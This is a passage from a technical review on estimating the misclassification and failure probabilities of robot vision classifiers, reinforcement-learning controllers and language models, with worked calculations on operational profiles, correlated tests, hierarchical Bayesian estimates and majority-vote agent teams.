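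None of these studies shows that the loop lowers the failure rate in operation. Zhao and colleagues presented only a plan. Huang and colleagues left closing the loop to future work, and their retraining experiment could not reveal errors that retraining had created, because it reused its seeds and found new errors by attacking the original networks. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes a common version of the loop, in which the target is to classify a certain share of adversarial examples correctly, such as 80%. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* comes closest, with a cycle that estimates accuracy from operational inputs and retrains on them, but it describes its results as preliminary.

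A direct comparison would run the old and new classifiers on the same fresh operational demands. People would need to label only the inputs on which the two disagree, since the others cannot affect the difference in error rates. If retraining halved a pmi of 0.002 without causing new errors, 6,000 demands would produce about six disagreements, all in favour of the new version. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either version, the probability that all six would favour the new one is 1/64.

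## Case studies on underwater and ground robots

Fresh operational demands have to come from a working system. Dong and colleagues tried their reliability model on two robots, a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle. Some of the same researchers then adapted the model to a vehicle that a neural network steers directly.

### A simulated underwater inspection

The underwater vehicle is a BlueROV2, a small craft with eight thrusters. Dong and colleagues simulated it with a stereo camera, sonar and motion sensors. It must follow a planned route, recognise and inspect objects, keep a safe distance from them and finish by docking in a cage. The simulated water tank contains six kinds of object: the docking cage, a pipe, a floating ball, an oil barrel, a gas tank and a gas canister. The training images came from a larger simulated pool, to keep the network from overfitting to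 the water tank.

The YOLOv3 network draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. A variational autoencoder compressed each image from 196,608 coordinates (256 × 256 pixels in three colours) to eight. Dong and colleagues estimated the operational profile from the compressed images and tested norm balls of radius 0.06 in pixel space.

The paper uses a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find out how a wrong label could cause harm. In a HAZOP, a team of experts applies guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to each flow of information in a system. Misclassification is one cause of a wrong value in the flow from the object detector to the path planner, and it can lead to erratic navigation, a collision or a failed inspection. The proposed remedies include acoustic guidance, keeping the maximum safe distance when the label is uncertain, and requiring a minimum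 reliability from the classifier on critical objects.

Dong and colleagues arranged these causes and consequences into chains and joined the chains into a fault tree. In the part they published, the top event is the loss of a safe distance to an object. Misclassification is a basic event, connected to the top event through three intermediate events.

They did not give the top event a numerical target. They wanted to base it on the failure rates of the human divers and remote operators who presumably did such inspections before, but those data may not exist, so they urged manufacturers and operators to start collecting them. Suppose such records showed that divers come too close to an object on one inspection in 500. If the vehicle classifies ten objects per inspection, and half of its misclassifications bring it too close, its pmi must be at most about 0.0004 to match the divers. Without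 a target, the fault tree shows where pmi enters the safety calculation but not how low it has to be, so there is no way to judge whether an estimated pmi is acceptable.

### Adversarial training on two robots

The ground vehicle is a Jackal, a wheeled robot that Dong and colleagues ran in a physical test area with five kinds of traffic sign: stop, park, cycle, cross and one-way. For each robot, they trained one YOLOv3 network normally and another with adversarial training. The table gives the average precision on test images, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. For each robot, it shows the mean over all classes and the classes with the largest and smallest falls.

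| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **Underwater vehicle, mean of six classes** | **0.917** | **0.854** |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| **Ground vehicle, mean of five classes** | **0.988** | **0.801** |
| One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Cross sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |

Precision fell on both robots, but the estimated pmi improved for the underwater vehicle and got worse for the ground vehicle. Dong and colleagues explain this by describing reliability as the product of generalisation (how well the network handles new images) and robustness. On the ground vehicle, the loss of generalisation outweighed the gain in robustness.

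Adversarial training multiplied mean precision by 0.93 for the underwater vehicle and by 0.81 for the ground vehicle. If mean precision stands in for generalisation, robustness would have to rise by roughly 7% and 23%, respectively, to keep the product of generalisation and robustness the same. Since robustness cannot exceed 1, adversarial training could not have raised the ground vehicle's product if its normally trained network already had a robustness above 0.81.

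The product is only an approximation to the model's own formula. Let $g$ be the share of central images that the classifier labels correctly, $\rho$ the average share of the surrounding ball that it gets right when the centre is right, and $\sigma$ the same share when the centre is wrong. With equal weights,

$$1 - \text{pmi} = g\rho + (1-g)\sigma$$

This equals the product $g\rho$ only if the classifier is wrong throughout every ball whose centre it mislabels.

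Even where the product is exact, two networks with the same product can perform very differently. One might label 98% of clean images correctly and stay correct on 80% of the noise around them, while another might score 80% and 98%. Both have a reliability of 0.784, but on a camera with almost no noise, the first mislabels 2% of images and the second 20%.

The larger the ball's radius, the more the reliability estimate depends on the classifier's behaviour under noise. At a radius of zero, the estimate is the ordinary error rate. Because the radius comes from the spacing between classes in the dataset and not from measurements of the camera, it could affect which of two networks looks more reliable for reasons unrelated to the robot's work. An engineer choosing between them should compare their errors on clean images and under realistic noise separately.

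Mean precision also has a weakness, because it gives every class equal weight. An overall pmi would hardly reflect the poor result for the docking cage, since the underwater vehicle may encounter pipes all day and the cage only at the end of a mission. But the vehicle must recognise the cage to dock safely. A separate pmi for each critical object would show the poor result.

### What the robot estimates leave out

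A pmi covers only one way an object detector can fail. Dong and colleagues divide the detector's job into classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it afterwards. They assess only classification and leave the rest to future work. The HAZOP guide words show this gap, since "too late" and "no value" are separate from the "wrong value" that a misclassification produces.

Functions other than classification could easily account for most of the risk. If a detector mislabels 1% of objects, mislocates 2%, detects 1% too late and loses track of 3%, it makes an error on up to 7% of objects, although its pmi is 0.01.

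Dong and colleagues also filtered out images with several objects, though they mention that one could instead use the label of the largest or most important object. If the balls were also built around the remaining images, the estimated pmi applies only to scenes with a single object. Suppose 30% of a robot's images show several objects, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of those but only 1% of the rest. The pmi across all images is then 0.022, more than twice the 0.01 for single-object images.

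Compression may also make the ground vehicle's test images noticeably different from what the camera recorded. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss on training images was 0.0113, compared with 0.0026 for the underwater vehicle. If these are mean squared errors, a typical pixel in the decoded traffic scenes is off by about 0.11.

Dong and colleagues do not compare either robot's estimated pmi with misclassifications counted on later missions. They show that the estimates settle and their variance shrinks as they sample more balls, but an estimate can settle on the wrong value. They came closest to an independent check with CORONET, a medical tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The model's result for CORONET agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the calculation, but random samples drawn by a computer cannot establish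 how often the tool is wrong about real patients.

In principle, a predicted pmi would be simple to check in the field. If the prediction is 0.01, 1,000 new independent demands should produce between 4 and 17 errors about 98% of the time. A count outside that range would be strong evidence against the prediction.

### Robots controlled by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. Its inputs have no correct labels, and a failure is a crash at any point in a sequence of actions. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the cell model to robot controllers trained this way. Each demand is a random starting state, and reliability is measured as the probability of a crash per starting state.

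Reachability analysis replaces the robustness test. A program encloses the robot's possible starting states in a small region, to allow for sensor error. It calculates a range that must contain every action the network could choose from there, and then a region that must contain every state those actions could lead to. Repeating this step by step produces a strip that contains all possible paths. If the strip never touches an obstacle, every start in the region is safe. The model then adds up the failure probabilities of the regions, weighted by how often the robot starts in each:

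$$\text{probability of a crash} = \sum_i G(C_i)\,\bigl(1 - \Pr(\text{safe from } C_i)\bigr)$$

Here $G(C_i)$ is the weight of the starting region $C_i$. The method avoids the oracle problem because the geometry of the strip and the obstacle determines whether a path is safe, so nobody has to label anything.

The strip also contains paths that the robot would never take. It widens at each step because the program has to round every range outwards. An existing tool called POLAR widened it so quickly that almost every start looked unsafe. Dong and colleagues changed the tool so that it approximates only the ReLU neurons whose input could have either sign. This made the strips narrower and, in a comparison, cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to 6.7 seconds.

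One case study applied the method to a BlueROV2 underwater vehicle learning to dock in a cage, in simulation and in a water tank, with 500 starting states. The method gave a lower reliability estimate than ordinary sampling of single paths. This was expected, because the program counts a start as unsafe if any path in its strip might hit the cage. In an earlier version of the study, Dong and colleagues call the vehicle's reliability "not very high" and attribute this to training that rewarded quick docking and ignored safety, so the vehicle headed straight for the cage.

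The physical trials could not confirm the predicted crash rate because the researchers, to avoid damaging the vehicle, ran it only from starts that the analysis had found safe. Such runs can expose a false "safe" verdict, but they cannot show whether the vehicle would crash from the other starts. A few successful runs are also weak evidence that the safe verdicts are correct. After 30 successful dockings, the crash rate from these starts could still be as high as 9.5% (95% upper confidence limit).

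The operational profile is also weak. The researchers placed the vehicle at random starting points and treated the resulting distribution as the profile. Their estimates of this distribution converged as they added samples, but the distribution depends on the starting points they chose, and real missions might begin elsewhere. The analysis also needs a complete physical model of the vehicle and its surroundings, so a current that the model omits could carry the vehicle outside the strip.

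### A frame, an encounter or a mission

A docking attempt is a whole mission during which the classifier receives many images, so an assessor has to decide what counts as one demand. The next table shows how this choice affects the assessment of a robot that films at 20 frames a second, meets 40 objects an hour and works in half-hour missions. Claiming a pmi of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires 2,995 independent demands without an error.

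| Demand | Failure | Time to collect 2,995 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | One image gets the wrong label | 2.5 minutes |
| Encounter | An object gets the wrong label when it first comes into view | 75 hours |
| Mission | At least one error that affects safety | 1,500 hours |

Two and a half minutes of video cannot support the claim, because the frames show only one or two objects and each frame is nearly identical to the one before.

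The error rate per frame is also a poor measure of harm, because it doesn't depend on how the errors are spread across objects. Suppose a robot passes 40 objects an hour and each stays in view for 100 frames, which gives 4,000 object frames. If 100 of these are misclassified, the error rate is 2.5%. Tracking software can correct the errors by majority vote if only two or three occur in each encounter. But if all 100 occur on the same stop sign, the robot misreads that sign the whole time it is in view.

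In their template for safety arguments, Dong and colleagues treat each encounter with an object as one input. The input is the frame that captures the object's "birth", for example when it first covers more than a certain number of pixels. They regard these frames as independent and leave later frames to the tracking function. Because an approaching object is small at its birth and grows afterwards, an assessor who drew a test set from whole videos would include too many large, easy views.

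Encounters can still depend on one another, because murky water affects every object on a mission and an inspection vehicle may return to the same pipe each week. Using a mission as the unit is therefore safer, but a mission takes far longer to test, and several errors in one mission count as one result. With a pmi of 0.001 per encounter and 20 independent encounters per mission, about 2% of missions contain an error.

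The choice of demand also matters when sampling norm balls. If an assessor samples 1,000 norm balls around frames from 50 encounters, and the 20 frames from each encounter are nearly identical, the standard error is about 4.5 times what the formula for independent balls gives.

### When failures come in clusters

Autonomous vehicles and aircraft controls have the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow a test to be a response to a single input, a sequence of inputs or a mile of driving. They explain that failures may cluster because a system's inputs drift into a region where it fails and stay there for a while, because a first failure corrupts the software's internal state, or because conditions steadily get harder.

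They describe clustering with the Klotz model, which Salako and Zhao had already used for tests without failures. It has two parameters: the probability $p$ that any given test fails, and the probability $a$ that a failure follows a failure. If $a$ equals $p$, the tests are independent. If $a$ is larger, failures come in bursts with an average length of $1/(1-a)$. The probability of passing $n$ tests in a row is

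$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-a)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

For a classifier with $p = 0.001$, the chance of passing 2,995 independent tests is 5%. If $a$ is 0.9, so that a burst of failures lasts ten tests on average, the chance rises to 74%. Reducing it to 5% again takes about 29,900 tests, ten times as many. When failures are rare, the number of tests needed grows roughly in proportion to the average burst length.

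An assessor rarely knows $a$. Salako and Zhao therefore ask only how confident the assessor is that the tests are positively correlated and how confident they are that the system meets its design goal. They find the least favourable prior distribution consistent with those two levels of confidence. In one example, the goal is a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and the system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1, over 2,000 times as high.

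The bound is so high because one pessimistic explanation remains plausible after any number of clean tests. Suppose the failure probability is just above the claimed bound $b$, and the tests are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them fail or none do. A clean record then has a probability of about $1-b$, however long it is. Other explanations, including a small but nonzero failure probability with independent tests, become less likely as testing continues. Confidence in the bound can therefore fall as the clean record grows. This does not happen if the software might be perfect, as a simple reactor shutdown program might be, but nobody expects an image classifier to be perfect.

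A few failures can help, because a failure followed by a long run of successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after much more testing. However, if the assessor's initial belief in correlation is too strong compared with the belief in the design goal, no number of further successes will restore any confidence.

For a robot, perfect correlation between errors is an extreme assumption, and video can provide evidence against it. Recordings of past errors show how many consecutive frames, encounters or missions each error affected. If misreadings almost always end with the encounter, the assessor has a reason to treat encounters as separate demands. If they last as long as the water stays murky, the assessor should count missions instead and spread them over different days and conditions.

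## Extending the model to language models and other foundation models

A robot's classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a tester can count its mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count for a language model, because it can receive any request and many answers may be acceptable. Xingyu Zhao, who worked on the Liverpool model, and several groups of colleagues have since tried to estimate the reliability of such systems.

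### What carries over to text

The Liverpool model relies on distance to keep inputs with different correct labels out of the same cell, but distance between texts is a poor guide to meaning. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one letter. Two requests with no words in common can also mean the same thing. For text, a cell small enough to guarantee a single correct answer would therefore be too small to be useful.

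There is often no single correct label either. A request for a polite refusal letter has many good answers, and two reviewers may disagree about whether a particular letter is good. Even when a question has only one right answer, the grader has to recognise it in any wording.

Kernel density estimation needs inputs with a fixed number of coordinates. An assessor could convert each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that usually places similar texts close together, and estimate the density of the embeddings. But Zhao warns that two requests with similar embeddings are not necessarily the same task. A full operational profile would also have to cover the user's language, the earlier conversation and any documents the system retrieves.

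A proof needs a region of inputs, a precise condition for a correct answer, and the network's internal parameters. Nobody has a formula for "all the ways to ask this question" or for "helpful advice", and users of commercial models usually have no access to the parameters. Many language models also generate their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time.

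The weighted sum still applies to language models because it is exact for any partition of the inputs. An assessor can sort requests into groups, such as Python questions and legal questions, estimate the model's failure rate in each group, and weight each rate by the group's share of use. This is close to the web-service scheme of Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo.

### HIP-LLM: a hierarchy of tasks

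Popov also worked on HIP-LLM, the hierarchical model that shares evidence between the subdomains of a domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define a language model's reliability in HIP-LLM as the probability that it completes the next $n$ tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and each fails with probability $\lambda$, this probability is $(1-\lambda)^n$.

The calculation starts at the bottom of the hierarchy. In subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, the language model completes $C_{ij}$ of $N_{ij}$ test tasks, and its unknown success probability is $\theta_{ij}$. The prior for $\theta_{ij}$ has a mean $\mu_i$ and a strength $\nu_i$, which every subdomain in the domain shares. For given values of $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$, the expected success probability after testing is

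$$\frac{C_{ij} + \mu_i\nu_i}{N_{ij} + \nu_i}$$

The prior therefore has the same weight as $\nu_i$ extra tasks. If the prior has a mean of 0.85 and a strength of 65, a model that solves 6 of 10 tasks gets an estimate of 0.82, while one that solves 600 of 1,000 gets 0.62.

The assessor doesn't know $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$, so HIP-LLM gives the mean $\mu_i$ a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, and the strength $\nu_i$ a gamma distribution with parameters $c$ and $d$. The assessor supplies a range for each of these four parameters. The program repeats the calculation for many combinations of values from these ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

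To express a belief correctly as ranges for the prior parameters $a$ and $b$, an assessor has to restrict the two together. For an assessor who expects a success probability between 0.8 and 0.9, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest letting $a$ vary from 8 to 18 and $b$ from 2 to 4. The prior mean is $a/(a+b)$, so $a = 8$ and $b = 4$ give 0.67, well below the intended range.

The operational weights that combine these estimates can be fixed numbers or have distributions of their own when usage is uncertain.

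Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied HIP-LLM to four language models from 2024 and 2025, using two coding and two reading benchmarks. They had no usage data, so they weighted each dataset in proportion to its size. The last row below applies those weights to the published accuracies.

| Task set | Weight | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
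| MBPP (basic Python) | 0.030 | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| DS-1000 (data science in Python) | 0.119 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.493 | 0.483 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 0.411 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 0.440 | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.840 | 0.859 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.80** | **0.68** | **0.81** | **0.81** |

The published account of the results contradicts these accuracies. It gives every model a chance of about 0.80 to 0.87 of completing the next task and ranks GPT-4o second, although GPT-4o's weighted average is 0.68, the lowest of the four. It also ranks Haiku last on RACE-H, where Haiku scored highest. Either the accuracies or the plotted curves must be wrong.

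HIP-LLM's intervals are easier to judge in a simulation where the true success probability is known. In one such simulation, that probability was 0.586, and there were 1,900 test results across four subdomains. Given the correct weights, HIP-LLM produced a 90% interval of 0.545 to 0.610. A simple calculation with a separate uniform prior for each subdomain gave 0.549 to 0.606, so allowing for doubt about the prior widened the interval by only 0.008. The same test with ten times as much data is hard to interpret, because two of HIP-LLM's three published ranges for the median lie entirely outside the corresponding 90% intervals.

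### How the usage mix changes the result

GPT-4o's overall accuracy depends heavily on the weights given to the two reading tasks, because it scores 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared the first, third and last of the mixes below. The percentages for the mixes are weighted averages of the accuracies above.

| BoolQ / RACE-H share of use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
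|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 80 / 20 | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 48 / 52 (by dataset size) | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 20 / 80 | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| 10 / 90 | 58.8% | 84.6% |

Moving from an 80/20 mix to a 20/80 mix raises GPT-4o's failure probability from 16.2% to 37.7% and cuts its chance of completing ten tasks in a row from 17% to 0.9%. Sonnet's results barely change because it does about equally well on both tasks. More benchmark questions would narrow the uncertainty in each accuracy estimate but not help an assessor choose between the rows.

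### Random changes to a prompt

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the local part of the cell model for text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a written prompt. ProTIP estimates the probability that a small random change to a prompt leaves the pictures essentially the same:

$$R(x) = \sum_{x'} I\{\text{same distribution of images for } x \text{ and } x'\}\,\Pr(x')$$

The sum covers altered prompts $x'$ whose embeddings are close to that of the original prompt $x$. This condition replaces the norm ball, and images are compared instead of labels.

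The program alters letters in, for example, 10% of the words, turning "dog" into "daog". It generates a set of images from each prompt and scores how well every image matches the original text. If the scores for the altered prompt are lower in a statistical test, that prompt counts as an adversarial example. The program compares the images in up to five stages and stops early when the result is clear. It keeps drawing altered prompts until a lower bound on $R(x)$ reaches a target or the budget runs out.

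For one prompt given to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 altered versions (87%) passed. The first stage settled 246 of those, which saved most of the image generation. Zhang and colleagues also used ProTIP to compare three spelling correctors on 36 prompts, and Python's Autocorrect protected the model best.

They report that ProTIP typically needs 50 to 350 altered prompts, and that in one test it confirmed a target of 0.8 after 78. That result doesn't follow from the inequality they print. With natural logarithms, 78 prompts are too few at any confidence level, and 95% confidence requires at least 146 even if none of the alterations affects the images. With base-10 logarithms, 78 could be enough, but the bound's guarantee would no longer be proven. A tester who fixed the sample size in advance would need only 14 altered prompts, all of them passing, to show with 95% confidence that $R(x)$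 is at least 0.8.

A target of 0.8 is too low to support a reliability claim, since one altered prompt in five could still spoil the pictures. ProTIP also measures robustness, not astuteness, so a model that always draws a cat when asked for a dog can pass. A program generates the random letter changes, so their frequencies may not match those of the errors people make.

The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) lists ProTIP as the only study of probabilistic robustness for these models at that time. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compared how well images matched their descriptions before and after prompt changes, and found Kolors the most stable model and Playground-v2.5 the least. Such average scores do not bound a failure probability.

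### Rewording and repeating a request

For language models, Zhao separates what users want from how they express it. Let $P_u(d)$ be the probability that user group $u$ makes demand $d$, and let $K_u(x \mid d)$ be the probability that they express it as the text $x$. If $f_u(x)$ is the probability that the reply to $x$ fails to meet their needs, the overall failure probability is

$$\lambda_u = \sum_d P_u(d) \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\, f_u(x)$$

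The inner sum plays the role of the cell failure probability. In an invented example, customers ask about a refund in full sentences 70% of the time, in a few keywords 25% and with several typing errors 5%. If the model fails on 1%, 4% and 20% of these, respectively, its failure probability for this demand is 0.027. A tester who tried only full sentences would estimate 0.010.

Wording can matter far more than this. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The study doesn't show how often wording causes failures in use, because nobody measured how often users write in each format. Zhao also warns against adding this variation to test requests from real users, which already include it.

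Repeating an identical request reveals less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 MBPP tasks. It solved 47.1% of them in one attempt and 49.4% in at least one of three attempts, a difference of six tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 85%. Instead, the model mostly failed the same tasks each time.

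The hazard-statement study by Tunctürk and colleagues has the same pattern. They ran three language models ten times on each of nine chemical substances. Three calls failed for technical reasons, leaving 267 results. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model, got three substances wrong in all ten runs and made no errors on the other six. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures were on one substance.

GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. The 95% upper limit on its failure probability is 3.3% if those runs were independent demands, but 28% if only the nine substances count as independent. Even the 28% limit assumes that the substances were selected at random, and Tunctürk and colleagues did not select them that way.

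### Teams of agents

Tunctürk and colleagues used these results to assess a team of agents, language models that each carry out part of a task. They describe how failures combine with a structure function, a formula that gives the system's failure probability from those of its parts. For a majority vote among three agents in subdomain $k$, it is

$$\theta_{\text{sys},k} = \theta_{V,k} + (1-\theta_{V,k})\,\Phi_k$$

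where $\theta_{V,k}$ is the probability that the voting program itself fails and $\Phi_k$ is the probability that at least two agents fail.

For substances with several hazard statements, the observed failure rates were 0 for GPT-5-mini, 0.101 for Gemini and 0.429 for Qwen. If the agents fail independently, $\Phi_k$ is 0.101 × 0.429, or 0.043. On these figures, the vote fails more often than GPT-5-mini alone because the two weaker agents can outvote it.

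The table gives each system's range of estimated failure probability across both subdomains. In the last column, each substance counts once, and it counts as a failure if the system got it wrong in most runs.

| System | Failures observed | Range, every run counted | Range, every substance counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.0005–0.036 | 0.004–0.335 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 0.082–0.126 | 0.119–0.418 |
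| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 0.339–0.377 | 0.327–0.564 |
| Majority vote, calculated from the agents | – | 0.036–0.062 | 0.048–0.407 |
| Majority vote, observed | 1 of 90 | 0.012–0.050 | 0.004–0.322 |

The best agent appears to match or beat the calculated vote when every run is counted, but when each substance is counted once, the ranges overlap too much to tell which is better. The ranges also reflect only the choice of prior. For Qwen's 30 failures in 70 runs on substances with several statements, the published range is 0.423 to 0.437, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval is about 0.32 to 0.55.

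The comparison with GPT-5-mini benefits from hindsight, since a designer may not know beforehand which agent is best. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that single agents made. Its only failure came when a technical fault removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and Qwen left out a hazard statement. The structure function does not include this fallback rule.

Tunctürk and colleagues also considered a voting program that fails on 5% of demands, which raises the system's range to 0.083–0.108 and removes most of the vote's advantage over Gemini alone. They then allowed for a shared cause of failure, such as a misleading page that defeats all three agents at once. Attributing all of the best agent's failures to such a cause raises the upper end of the original range only from 0.062 to 0.072. We cannot tell from the data how strongly the agents' failures are linked.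 Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although independence predicts about three joint failures. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so their failures would fall on different substances four times in seven by chance alone.

### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a language model together with the people who use it. Two groups can use the same model and experience different failure rates because they ask for different things, word their requests differently or judge the answers by different standards. A refusal to answer may be a failure for one group and the right response for another.

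Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard an OpenAI report on how people use ChatGPT as the most comprehensive usage data available. An average over all ChatGPT users could still give the wrong weights for a hospital or a law firm. Different standards for what counts as a failure would change the failure probabilities as well as the weights.

Zhao's example is a customer-support system that answers billing questions. The claim specifies the customers, the version of the system, one complete conversation as the demand, and a list of serious failures such as wrong billing advice. The operator accepts the system only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence is not good enough. Roughly 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would produce those figures. If the rate stayed at 1.8%,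 the operator would need about 1,450 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

The scheme remains a research plan. Zhao has not tested it as a whole, and the numbers are hypothetical.

### Whether a subdomain is a cell

Like a cell, a subdomain has a weight and a failure probability in the calculation. But one label can't cover every input in a subdomain as broad as "Python questions", so calling it a cell wrongly suggests that it reduces the number of labels needed.

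Tunctürk and colleagues also require the demands within a subdomain to be exchangeable in difficulty, meaning the assessor has no prior reason to expect one to be harder than another. Python questions do not meet this condition. If a model fails on 5% of short scripts and 50% of large programs, its failure probability is 23% for a user whose requests are 60% short scripts and 45.5% for one whose requests are 10% short scripts. The weight of "Python questions" could be the same for both users. Drawing test requests at random from the user's own work solves this, because the average failure rate then estimates the failure probability for that user's mix. Benchmark questions can replace these requests only if their mix matches the user's.

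Conversations that build on earlier messages are a further difficulty because HIP-LLM assumes each task starts in a fresh session. To test this assumption, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one long session, then recalculated the results with success probabilities of 0.940 and 0.945 instead of 0.915. The estimates shifted smoothly, but changing the success probability does not reproduce the clustering of failures, which is the main problem with dependent tests. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) addresses this with a hidden Markov model, in which the conversation moves between unobserved states that affect the chance of failure. A conversation that has gone wrong could then stay in a bad state for several tasks.

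Graders also make errors. Zhao notes that language models used as judges can favour longer answers or their own output, and that people overlook some mistakes, particularly on hard questions. As with the automated oracles for images, false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags between 1% and 3% of good answers, a measured failure rate of 2.9% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0 to 2.1%.

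### How small a failure probability the data can support

For open-ended requests graded by people or other models, current data can at best support a claim that the probability of failure is below a few per cent. A perfect score on the 257 MBPP tasks would give a 95% upper limit of 1.2% on that probability, and the four models in the HIP-LLM study failed more than half of those tasks.

A claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands is possible for a narrow task whose results a program can check exactly. As for any other system, the claim requires 2,995 independent demands from actual users without a failure. Repeated runs of the same request do not count. A grader that misses 30% of failures would raise the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.0010 to 0.0014.

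If the assessor combines separate groups of requests, the weights must also be very accurate. Moving 1% of use from a group that almost never fails to one that fails 20% of the time adds 0.002 to the failure probability, twice the claimed probability.

The evidence can also become outdated before the assessor finishes collecting it. Checking 2,995 conversations at 100 a day takes a month. Zhao cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If the provider changes the model during the month, the assessor has to justify combining results from both versions or start the count again.
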